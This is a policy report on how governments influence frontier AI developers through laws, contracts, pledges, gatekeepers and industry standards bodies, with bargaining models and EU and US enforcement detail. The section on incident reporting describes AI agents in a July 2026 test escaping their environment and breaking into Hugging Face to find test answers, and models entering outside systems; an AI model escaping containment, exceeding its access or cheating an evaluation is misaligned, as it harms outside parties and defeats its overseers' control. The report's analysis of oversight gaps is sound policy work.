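# Government leverage over frontier AI developers and their industry safety bodies

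## The developers, the governments and the organisations between them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Only a handful of companies do this, most of them American. Governments want a say in how these companies build, test and release their models, because the most capable ones could help people carry out cyber attacks or make biological weapons as well as do ordinary work. A government can pass laws, use security powers, attach conditions to contracts, press the suppliers of chips and computing power, or ask for voluntary promises. The developers have begun to set safety norms together, so officials who once dealt with each company separately may soon deal with an organisation that represents several of them.

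### Who the frontier developers are

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use. They are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Meta's Superintelligence Labs; and xAI, Elon Musk's company, which Epoch lists as SpaceXAI and the White House lists as SpaceX. The unit is one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

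| Developer | Capacity in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| xAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals overlap too much to settle who led. Hardware ownership matters more to a government than the ranking, and the five differ sharply in how much they own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. The Google and Meta laboratories belong to parent companies that own enormous amounts of hardware.

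"Frontier" is a relative term, but a statute needs a fixed threshold. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to train a model. Epoch AI explains that the law treats models above this threshold as posing "systemic risks". As training budgets grow, models well behind the leaders will cross it too.

Cost is the main reason there are so few of these companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars, with costs growing about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a cluster of 100,000 chips as the working unit of frontier computing in 2026. Such a cluster requires $3 billion to $5 billion of capital and roughly 130 to 180 megawatts of grid power.

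Even those figures understate the cost of staying at the frontier. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. Annual spending reaches tens of billions, when a single model costs hundreds of millions, for two reasons. Serving users took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and the final training run accounts for only a small share of research compute. A company at the frontier faces many plausible research directions and has to pay for experiments to learn which ideas work at scale, as Epoch AI found when it compared OpenAI with the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. Followers can avoid much of that cost by learning from publications, rumours and the leaders' own models.

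Revenue then widens the lead. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and revenue from those customers pays for more infrastructure. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they have much less to invest in infrastructure.

Catching up with the leading AI developers still costs much less than leading, which limits what a government can achieve by influencing five companies. Epoch AI's data put the best open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. If a government persuades the leading developers to withhold a dangerous capability, it may gain about half a year before a model with a comparable capability is free to download.

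Akimitsu (2026), an economist writing in *Artificial Intelligence*, disputes the usual picture of a narrow market. Akimitsu applies the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Usage of frontier models scores about 1,150, equivalent to nearly nine equal firms and well below the 1,800 at which US agencies call a market highly concentrated. This result and the table above can both be right, because Akimitsu measures whose models people use today, while the table shows who has the capacity to build the next generation. The table is the better guide for an official worried about the most capable systems.

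### What leverage means

Leverage is a government's ability to get a developer to do what it would not otherwise have done. It is hard to judge what a developer would have done anyway, and much of what looks like government influence does not meet this definition. For example, six companies promised in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary commitment of September 2026, to have an internal team check their safety controls. But the law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that many developers already had internal safety teams, and a promise to continue an existing practice is not evidence of leverage.

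The same problem arises when companies ask for rules. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reported that on 30 November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately renewed their calls for tighter guardrails and pointed to their own decisions to pause the testing and release of some models. If they mean it, a government would need little leverage over these two companies to write those pauses into law, but much more to go beyond what they had volunteered or to bind a competitor that had volunteered nothing.

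A government can exert leverage in four ways. The most direct is to impose a legal duty and punish those who break it. The EU did this with the AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The British trade association techUK stresses in *EU releases final version of AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Act covers a provider in any country if people in the EU use its system's output. Compulsion does not depend on the developer's goodwill, but it requires a legislature willing to act and an agency able to detect breaches.

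Governments can influence developers through what they buy. The US government's America.gov programme, which will offer federal services through an AI chatbot, requires zero data retention, and the law firm Crowell & Moring advises prospective bidders to review their data flows with that in mind. Companies do not have to bid, but those that want the contract must accept the condition. A government can also punish a company by refusing to buy from it. If the US finds that a supplier endangers government systems, it can designate the supplier a supply-chain risk, which can shut it out of federal contracts and subcontracts. Anthropic has gone to court over such a designation.

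Persuading means getting agreement without a legal duty or a payment. The current US administration prefers persuasion. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But governments seldom rely on persuasion alone. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that the first White House commitments, made by seven companies in July 2023, were an immediate measure ahead of a longer push for legislation in Congress. Companies that expected such a law had a reason to sign beyond the merits of the request. The Accord's text makes legislation a weaker prospect, stating only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its steps into law.

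Fourth, a government can act through a third party to influence a developer that it cannot easily command, buy from or convince.

Governments differ in which of these they can use. The United States can try all four, because all five companies in the table have American owners. The EU has none of the five, but they want to sell in its market. Britain lacks the computing power and number of developers to compete with the United States or China, and has turned to convening instead, as The National reported in *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the country's G20 presidency to assemble a regulatory coalition of the willing. On 4 December 2026 King Charles III received executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon at Buckingham Palace to launch the Dumfries House Principles, which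 call on developers and deployers to share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The principles do not aim to shape future regulation. The event is evidence that Britain can get the companies to attend, but it is hard to infer more from it.

### Gatekeepers

A gatekeeper is a third party, such as a chip maker or cloud provider, that can withhold something a developer needs. Its power depends on whether the developer can get the same thing elsewhere. On Akimitsu's index of market concentration, the cloud market scores 1,410, so a developer that loses one provider can probably find another, though switching would take time and money. High-bandwidth memory, which three firms supply, scores 4,174. Advanced chip packaging scores 8,100 because a single firm does close to 90 percent of the work. The machines that print the most advanced chips come from one company and score the full 10,000. Akimitsu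 adds that the danger is losing these inputs, not paying more for them, since each is only a small part of the final cost.

To use gatekeepers, a government needs authority over them, and the narrowest points in the chain are often abroad. ASML, which makes those printing machines, is based in the Netherlands, where a proposed measure to curb China's access to chips has met opposition. Gatekeepers also have their own interests. Google rents computing power to Anthropic and competes with it, and SpaceX now rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google while developing its own models. A government that asks such a company to cut off a customer is also asking it to cut off a rival, and should expect the rival to argue this in court. Gatekeepers do not act as a bloc either. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Nvidia signed the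 Accord alongside the five developers, while the heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon came to the White House that day but did not sign.

### Industry bodies

An industry body is an organisation that developers set up or join to agree on safety practices. Unlike a gatekeeper, which gets its power from controlling an input, an industry body has only the power its members give it, unless a government adds some. How much members give varies widely.

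The weakest industry safety bodies are forums for sharing information. Members tell one another about incidents, attacks or test methods, which can spread good practice quickly. Each member decides for itself how to respond, and no rule requires it to act.

A standards body goes further and writes down good practice, such as how to test a model for a given danger or what an incident report should contain. It can be a government agency, like the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose guidance on managing the risks of generative AI the White House (2024) listed in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*. Following a standard is optional until a law or a customer's contract requires it. Standards are useful to governments because the technical drafting is already complete when a legislature decides to act.

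A self-regulatory organisation writes rules for its members and punishes breaches, usually under a public regulator. The American model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, which oversees US brokers and investment firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA can fine firms or bar them from the business, and the Commission can overrule its decisions.

A body's name doesn't reliably show which of these it is. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan is modelled on FINRA, but Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, citing unnamed sources, that it would have no government oversight and that its enforcement powers are unsettled. Without the power to punish, it would be a standards body.

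### From the first commitments to the Accord's deadlines

Since 2023 the US federal government has relied mostly on promises, while the EU has legislated. American policy has shifted over time, though. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary regime for the government to examine frontier models before release; Alex Goryachev, a commentator, dates the order to 2 June and the finished framework to early August. By the end of September the same administration was endorsing what the president called corporate "self-policing". The date of the earliest entry below comes from a White House fact sheet that the Longterm Wiki reproduces. The later entries draw on AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) and on a Reuters dispatch that CNA (2026) carried.

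| Date | Event | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House | Longterm Wiki |
| September 2023 | More companies make similar commitments | Crowell & Moring |
| 26 July 2024 | The White House announces a further major commitment | White House |
| 10 July 2025 | The European Commission publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI | techUK |
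| 2 August 2025 | The EU's rules for general-purpose models take effect | techUK |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump orders a voluntary regime for examining models before release | Alex Goryachev |
| 15 September 2026 | OpenAI confirms that it is working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body | AFP |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the Accord | Hindustan Times |
| 4 October 2026 | The president announces a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy | Crowell & Moring |
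| 3 December 2026 | Officials and the six signatories set dates for carrying out the Accord | CNA |

Under the timetable from that last meeting, each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have its minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

An official choosing among these means first needs to know how far a government can steer a frontier developer at all, since the developer may already want what the government asks for or may be able to refuse without serious consequences. The official also needs to know whether organisation among developers helps the government, by letting it settle a rule with all of them at once, or hinders it, by letting them refuse together. Finally, the official needs to know which of the available channels, such as statutes, contracts, suppliers, promises and industry bodies, does the most to turn government policy into company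 practice.

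## Estimating how much leverage a government has

When a developer makes a promise to a government, it is often trying to avoid a law. How much it will promise depends on how likely it thinks the law is and how much the law would cost it. Economists modelled this bargain for pollution control in the 1990s, and officials can use the same reasoning to make a rough numerical estimate of their leverage over an AI company.

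### The bargain behind a pledge

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, studied a regulator who wants a polluter to cut emissions but cannot be sure that the legislature will require it. The regulator can offer the company a deal instead. If a law would cost the company C and has probability p of passing without a deal, then turning down the deal has an expected cost of p × C. The company therefore gains from any pledge that costs less than that.

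The regulator makes a similar comparison. The law would bring a benefit B, but only with probability p, so holding out for it is worth p × B. A pledge would bring a benefit b if the company kept all of it. If the company keeps only a share k, the pledge is worth k × b, and the regulator gains from accepting it when k × b is greater than p × B. Glachant (2004) points out in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* that early models assumed perfect enforcement, which is why they left out k.

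As a hypothetical example, suppose a law on model testing would cost a developer $400 million a year and has a 25% chance of passing. The developer will then accept any pledge that costs up to $100 million a year. If the law's benefit to the government is 100 and the pledge's is 40, holding out for the law is worth 25. Taking the pledge is better only if the developer keeps more than 62.5% of it. If the developer keeps 80%, the government gets 32 and was right to take the deal. If the developer keeps half, the government gets 20 and should have held out.

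The table below keeps the same invented costs and benefits and changes only the chance of a law.

| Chance of a law (p) | Most the developer will spend on a pledge | Value to the government of holding out | Share of the pledge the developer must keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $40m | 10 | 25% |
| 25% | $100m | 25 | 62.5% |
| 50% | $200m | 50 | Even 100% is too little |

If the chance of legislation is 50%, the government should refuse this pledge even from a developer that always keeps its word. But it can ask for much more, because the developer is now willing to spend twice as much. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) likewise found that a higher chance of legislation generally produces larger cuts in pollution under a voluntary agreement. It also found that a single firm and its regulator can always reach a deal that benefits both. A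 deal is less likely with several firms, since each can leave the work to the others. However, *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) showed that part of an industry may still meet the target for everyone.

The 1998 model takes p as given. In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010), the regulator can raise p through effort, for example by gathering evidence that the pollution needs regulating. The more the law would achieve beyond what the company already does, the more effort is worthwhile. A company can therefore lower p by cutting some pollution before being asked to. In the example above, a developer that already delivers 30 of the law's 100 points leaves only 70 to gain, so the government has less reason to push for the bill.

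Fleckinger and Glachant found that early self-regulation leaves society worse off when a negotiated pledge follows, because it weakens the threat of legislation behind the pledge, but better off when the government's only option is to legislate. The result depends on the regulator being able to change the odds that a law passes; if it can change only the law's strictness, self-regulation doesn't affect welfare. Where effort does affect the odds, an official who hopes to negotiate should keep preparing the bill while the company announces its own measures.

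The model also assumes that a government that accepts a pledge can keep the law from passing. A US president can't do this alone. He can promise to veto a bill, but he cannot bind a later Congress, the state legislatures or the EU. The six companies that signed the Accord therefore got less protection than the polluter in the model, and had less reason to make demanding commitments.

Glachant models why a company would keep a pledge that no court can enforce. The regulator's only punishment in the model is to go back to the legislature, which takes time. The company keeps its pledge if doing so costs less than the later law plus the lobbying needed to soften it, both discounted because they lie in the future. A company that cares little about future costs may sign without intending to comply, just to postpone legislation.

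When a law is uncertain to pass, a developer may sign a pledge that it later has reason to break. Suppose the developer in the example has signed a pledge costing $100 million, the most it would accept. If it breaks the pledge, the government must start again on a law that would cost the developer $400 million but still has only a 25% chance of passing. If the developer counts this later cost at 80% of its face value, then, leaving lobbying aside, breaking the pledge has an expected cost of $80 million (0.8 × 25% × $400 million) and saves $100 million. The developer therefore has reason to keep only pledges that cost up to $80 million. If someone notices the breach, public anger could raise p and change this result.

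### What makes a threat credible

A threat of a penalty or law is credible when the developer believes the government can and will carry it out if the developer does not cooperate. A developer may doubt a committee chair who wants a law but lacks the votes, or a president whose party has the votes but who may be bluffing.

Halfteck's *Legislative Threats* (2006) uses game theory and ten case studies to examine how legislators change companies' behaviour by threatening to pass a law. Companies have reason to doubt such threats, because passing a law is much harder than threatening one. Halfteck considers three reasons a company might still believe a threat: the legislators have committed themselves in advance, have a reputation for following through, or feel strongly enough about the issue to act anyway.

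Álvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Ruling by bullying*, argues that officials who hold hearings, send formal letters or request information show more commitment than officials who only complain, so their threats are likely to have more effect. The studies in this review found that threats changed behaviour in industries as different as Swedish textiles, British utilities and hedge funds. Failed threats probably attract less research than successful ones, so this set of studies may overstate how often threats succeed. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, cites several scholars who think voluntary approaches work best with a strong regulatory threat behind them.

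Legal scholars disagree about whether regulators should govern by threat. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defends the practice in fast-changing industries, a description that fits frontier AI well. An agency that writes a binding rule too early may lock a mistake into law for years, while one that waits may let an industry settle its habits without public input. A speech or warning letter lets the agency influence companies while the facts are still unclear.

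One of Wu's examples is a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told internet providers to respect four freedoms of their users. The commission later investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls. In less than a month the company settled and paid $15,000.

Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, uses the same case against Wu. The commission had made no rule for Madison River to break, the company admitted no wrongdoing, and courts later held that the commission lacked authority for this kind of regulation. Brito also argues that an agency has options besides making an early rule or doing nothing, such as investigating, holding workshops or using emergency rulemaking. He argues that if an agency knows too little to write a good rule, it also knows too little to make a good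 threat, and that companies can't plan if they have to guess what officials want instead of reading published rules. He says a safety agency's threats drove the maker of Buckyballs, a magnetic desk toy, out of business.

*Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (Cortez, 2014) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration relied on informal threats to regulate computerised medical devices, and how those threats became outdated as computing changed. The Federal Communications Commission, by contrast, turned its early threats about the internet into binding rules. Cortez concludes that an agency should use threats only for a short time, as a step towards binding rules.

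Madison River's small size matters for estimating leverage because a small company may prefer paying $15,000 to fighting a federal agency, even if it would win. Frontier developers can afford to fight, and Anthropic is already in court over its supply-chain-risk designation. A threat without clear legal authority therefore gives a government much less leverage over them.

A government has more leverage over companies when it buys a lot of what they sell. Brito writes that the Food and Drug Administration sometimes advised government purchasers not to deal with a company until it had answered a warning letter. The federal government is the country's largest buyer of prescription drugs, so drug companies often had little choice but to comply.

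Halfteck finds that threats work but thinks legislators should not use them, because threats let a few legislators change policy without a majority vote, a presidential signature or judicial review. Halfteck would prefer a statute that takes effect later and expires under set conditions. This would also make the threat more credible, since the legislature would already have passed it.

### The odds of a US law

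In mid-September 2026 a developer had little reason to expect a federal law soon. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Congress had essentially run out of time to act before the midterm elections. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without consensus and a president opposed to regulation. Six companies signed the Accord two weeks later. With p so low, the model predicts that they would accept only a pledge that required little of them, and many developers were already doing some of what the Accord called for.

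The November elections raised p. Democrats won at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

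Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even with these majorities, four Republicans would have to join all 56 Democrats. If the president vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, about 31 more votes than Democrats have in the House and 11 more than they have in the Senate. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* adds that Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing, liability and taxation, and that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections. It gives the best odds to bipartisan measures such as children's online safety and controls on chip exports.

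An official can estimate p by multiplying the chances of each step. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a testing bill has a 50% chance of passing both chambers. Suppose also that, if it passes, there is a 40% chance that the president signs it or that Congress attaches it to a spending bill he is unwilling to veto. Then p is 20%.

Amendments can change C as well as p. In July 2026 a Republican and a Democrat introduced the FRONTIER Act, a House bill covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Bipartisan sponsorship improves its chances in the Senate. The bill originally barred states from adding new obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which would have spared developers from following different rules in different states. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in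 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, released a revised outline that lets stricter state laws survive. This change makes the bill less attractive to developers and gives them more reason to lobby against it.

State legislatures are a separate source of risk for developers. States enacted 131 of the 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, or about 12%, according to a trade association's count cited by Broadband Breakfast. The count includes AI bills of every kind, so this rate is only a crude starting point for estimating a particular bill's chances. But a developer faces many legislatures at once, and a strict law in one large state could be enough to change its practices. In 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law after the same association asked for a veto.

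Congress can also exert pressure before it votes. According to the National Law Review, House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies can decline, so their response will be early evidence of how seriously they take the new majority.

### What weakens a government's position

The most important constraint is probably the economy's dependence on AI investment. Anthropic and OpenAI spend tens of billions of dollars on compute each year, much of it with cloud providers, so a law that slowed the two developers would also hurt other companies. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump sees the industry as an engine of the American stock market and has bristled at anything that could hinder it. Investment on this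 scale therefore makes a veto more likely, which lowers p.

Officials should check claims about economic damage before they act on them. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on the association's assumptions.

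Developers can also argue that any delay helps their Chinese competitors. AP reports that Trump, too, considers the industry critical to global competition. The argument is stronger against long delays than against modest compliance costs, because OpenAI and Anthropic earn far more than their Chinese rivals and could bear some extra expense. Rivalry with China also makes other laws more likely. Crowell & Moring think Congress may restrict AI chip exports even before the new members take their seats.

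A government's own need for the models weakens its threats too. An agency that builds a public service on one developer's model, as the US could do with America.gov, will hesitate to ban that developer. Keeping a second supplier ready costs money, but it makes the threat to drop the first one believable.

A developer can also threaten to relocate or to withhold its products. Relocating does little to help a developer avoid a law like the EU's AI Act, which applies to providers abroad, and moving the hardware would be slow and expensive.

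Withholding a product is easier, and the threat is credible if the law would cost the developer more than it earns in that market. Suppose the hypothetical $400 million law applied in a country where the developer makes $240 million a year in profit. The developer would leave rather than comply, so the most it can lose is $240 million. With p at 25%, the most it would spend on a pledge falls from $100 million to $60 million. A small country therefore has less leverage than the EU, even if it threatens the same law.

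### A checklist for p, C and k

To estimate p, the chance of a law if the developer refuses to cooperate:

- Set a time limit, such as the end of the current Congress, and multiply the chances of each step up to then.
- Look for hearings, draft text or committee votes since the last warning. If there are none, assume that the developer has noticed.
- Estimate the developer's own view of p, because that determines what it will offer. Its lobbying and its statements to investors are better guides than its public welcome for regulation.

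To estimate C, the law's cost to the developer:

- Leave out anything the developer already does, and subtract what it would save if the law replaced a patchwork of state rules.
- Include delays to new models. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, so a $400 million compliance bill would be about 1% of that. Falling behind a competitor could cost much more.
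- Cap the total at the profit the developer would lose by leaving the market.

To estimate k, the share of the pledge that the developer will keep:

- Separate promises that have a date and a visible result from those that have neither.
- Check how much of its earlier commitments the developer kept.
- Compare the cost of keeping the pledge with the discounted expected cost of the law. If keeping it costs more, expect the developer to stop once attention moves elsewhere.
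- Find out who would notice a breach, and how soon.

Of these, k is the hardest to know. Votes and hearings give outsiders some evidence about p, and although a developer may exaggerate C, officials can check its claims against its spending and existing practices. Estimating k means predicting what a company will do in private after the government has given up its main threat. In the fuller version of Glachant's model, only the company knows how heavily it discounts future costs, and the regulator has to guess. Small errors in k can also change whether a deal is worth making. In the invented example, the deal is bad for the government if k is 50% and good if it is 80%, and an official could easily be unable to tell which is closer to the truth.

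A government can make k easier to estimate by asking for promises it can check. Officials will be able to see whether each signatory of the Accord has hired its external auditor on time, but they will need much longer to learn whether a signatory's new internal standards change how it tests its models.

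## Binding developers by law, at home and abroad

A government can punish a developer for breaking a law, but it has to guess how much of a voluntary promise the developer will keep. For punishment to work, the law has to cover the developer, set a verifiable duty, give an agency the means to verify it, and carry a penalty large enough to deter breaches.

### How a legal duty reaches a developer

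Legislators usually decide which developers a law covers by how much computation they use to train a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and apply their heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer can easily calculate whether it is covered, but training computation is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

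The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents. SB 53 relies more on disclosure. A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks, and must publish a report with each new model. Neither law requires a developer to get government approval before releasing a model.

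The European Commission has the strongest inspection powers. Its AI Office can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. California has no comparable inspection body. Developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can sue those that break the law.

| Law | Who it covers | Dates | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
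| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for developers earning over $500 million | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
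| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties on developers earning over $500 million | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The table leaves out Illinois's SB 315, another state measure on frontier developers. Officials should take its thresholds, dates and penalties from the official text.

An incident in July 2026 tested these reporting duties. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) could exploit software flaws. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* describes how an agent used a previously unknown flaw to get out of the test environment and onto the open internet. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to the test. Anthropic later checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three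 cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems.

California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. SB 53 makes a loss of control over a model reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls is also reportable, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer can therefore legally leave a serious hack unreported if nobody is physically hurt.

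OpenAI did notify the EU. But GovAI points out that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation after an incident, so regulators may have only the developer's account of what went wrong. A legislature could close both gaps by requiring developers to report any unauthorised entry into an outside system and by letting an agency appoint an investigator.

### What a breach costs

The Commission could fine a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue up to 3% of that, or $1.2 billion, which the developer would earn in about 11 days. It would earn California's maximum penalty of $1 million in 13 minutes and New York's $3 million in under 40. California would have to prove 1,200 separate violations to match the EU's maximum.

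Suppose this developer could earn an extra $50 million by skipping a required test and releasing a model early. A $1 million penalty would not stop it, even if the developer were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum fine would make the breach unprofitable if the developer thought it had more than about a 4% chance of having to pay.

Regulators seldom impose the maximum, so that comparison overstates the EU's leverage. If the developer expects a 10% chance of a fine at a tenth of the maximum, the expected cost is $12 million, which is still not enough to deter it. The cap also depends on the previous financial year's turnover, so a company whose revenue has just doubled from $20 billion to $40 billion faces a cap of $600 million.

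The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model, which could cost the developer more than any of these fines. The American state laws depend more on publicity. Once a developer has published its safety framework, investors, customers and prosecutors can compare its conduct with what the framework says.

### The European Commission's first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, just three weeks after its new powers began, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, found the office's earlier supervision very cooperative. The August requests showed that the office now expected providers to have finished their preparations, including the required documentation. It asked providers of models with systemic risk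 additional questions. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it find breaches that developers don't report.

The summer's incidents then became its main concern. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, convened the Act's scientific advisers, who include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A few days later in Dublin, she revealed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. According to Hardwareluxx, which cites Euronews, the Commission had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

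The Commission followed up on 6 November, asking the two companies how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had taken place in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen explained that the companies had sent incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A reporting duty can't solve that problem by itself, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

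In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, though the decision might slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. After four months of enforcement, the Commission had gathered a good deal of information but had made no finding against Anthropic or OpenAI.

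Any proceedings would have to settle whether the Act applies to these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules don't apply during testing, but argues that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on sale. If they are right, a developer could run its most dangerous experiments before launch without the Act applying. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission might instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

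The EU's code of practice gives developers a ready-made way to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is optional, but the legal duties apply either way, and the five leading developers made different choices:

- OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. The Commission said it would focus its supervision of signatories on whether they follow the code, which gives them a clearer idea of what it expects.
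- xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.
- Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It has to show by its own means that it complies with every duty, and the Commission warned that companies in this position might face more requests for information.

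OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code but still faced close questioning. Signing may even have made them easier to judge, because the code is more specific than the Act. For example, the Act requires a provider to report serious incidents without undue delay, while the code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Meta's refusal to sign has made its legal position less certain, and the Act still applies to it. OpenAI and Anthropic attracted attention because of their incidents, so the autumn's enforcement does not show that refusing is safer.

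### Using existing US law

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI, but AI developers must still obey general laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use the FTC Act to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and concerns something that matters to their decisions.

A public safety promise can meet that test. Suppose a developer advertises that outside experts test every model before release, and customers choose its product partly for that reason. If it then releases a model without the test, the advertisement is false. The FTC can act even if no law requires outside testing, as long as it has evidence that the developer made the promise and broke it, and that the promise mattered to customers.

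The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so it seeks an order, often through a settlement, requiring the company to change its conduct. If the company breaks the order, it faces civil penalties. Facebook agreed to such an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating the order. A first case against a frontier developer could matter mainly because it would put the company under a binding order for years.

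But a developer can protect itself by promising very little. If it says only that it "aims to" test its models, it is harder to catch breaking its word than if it says it tests all of them. The FTC may also struggle to show that consumers chose a chatbot because of a promise about bioweapons or runaway agents. It can act against unfair practices even when no promise was made, but only if there is substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. SB 53 is more direct, barring developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, whether or not a consumer relied on them.

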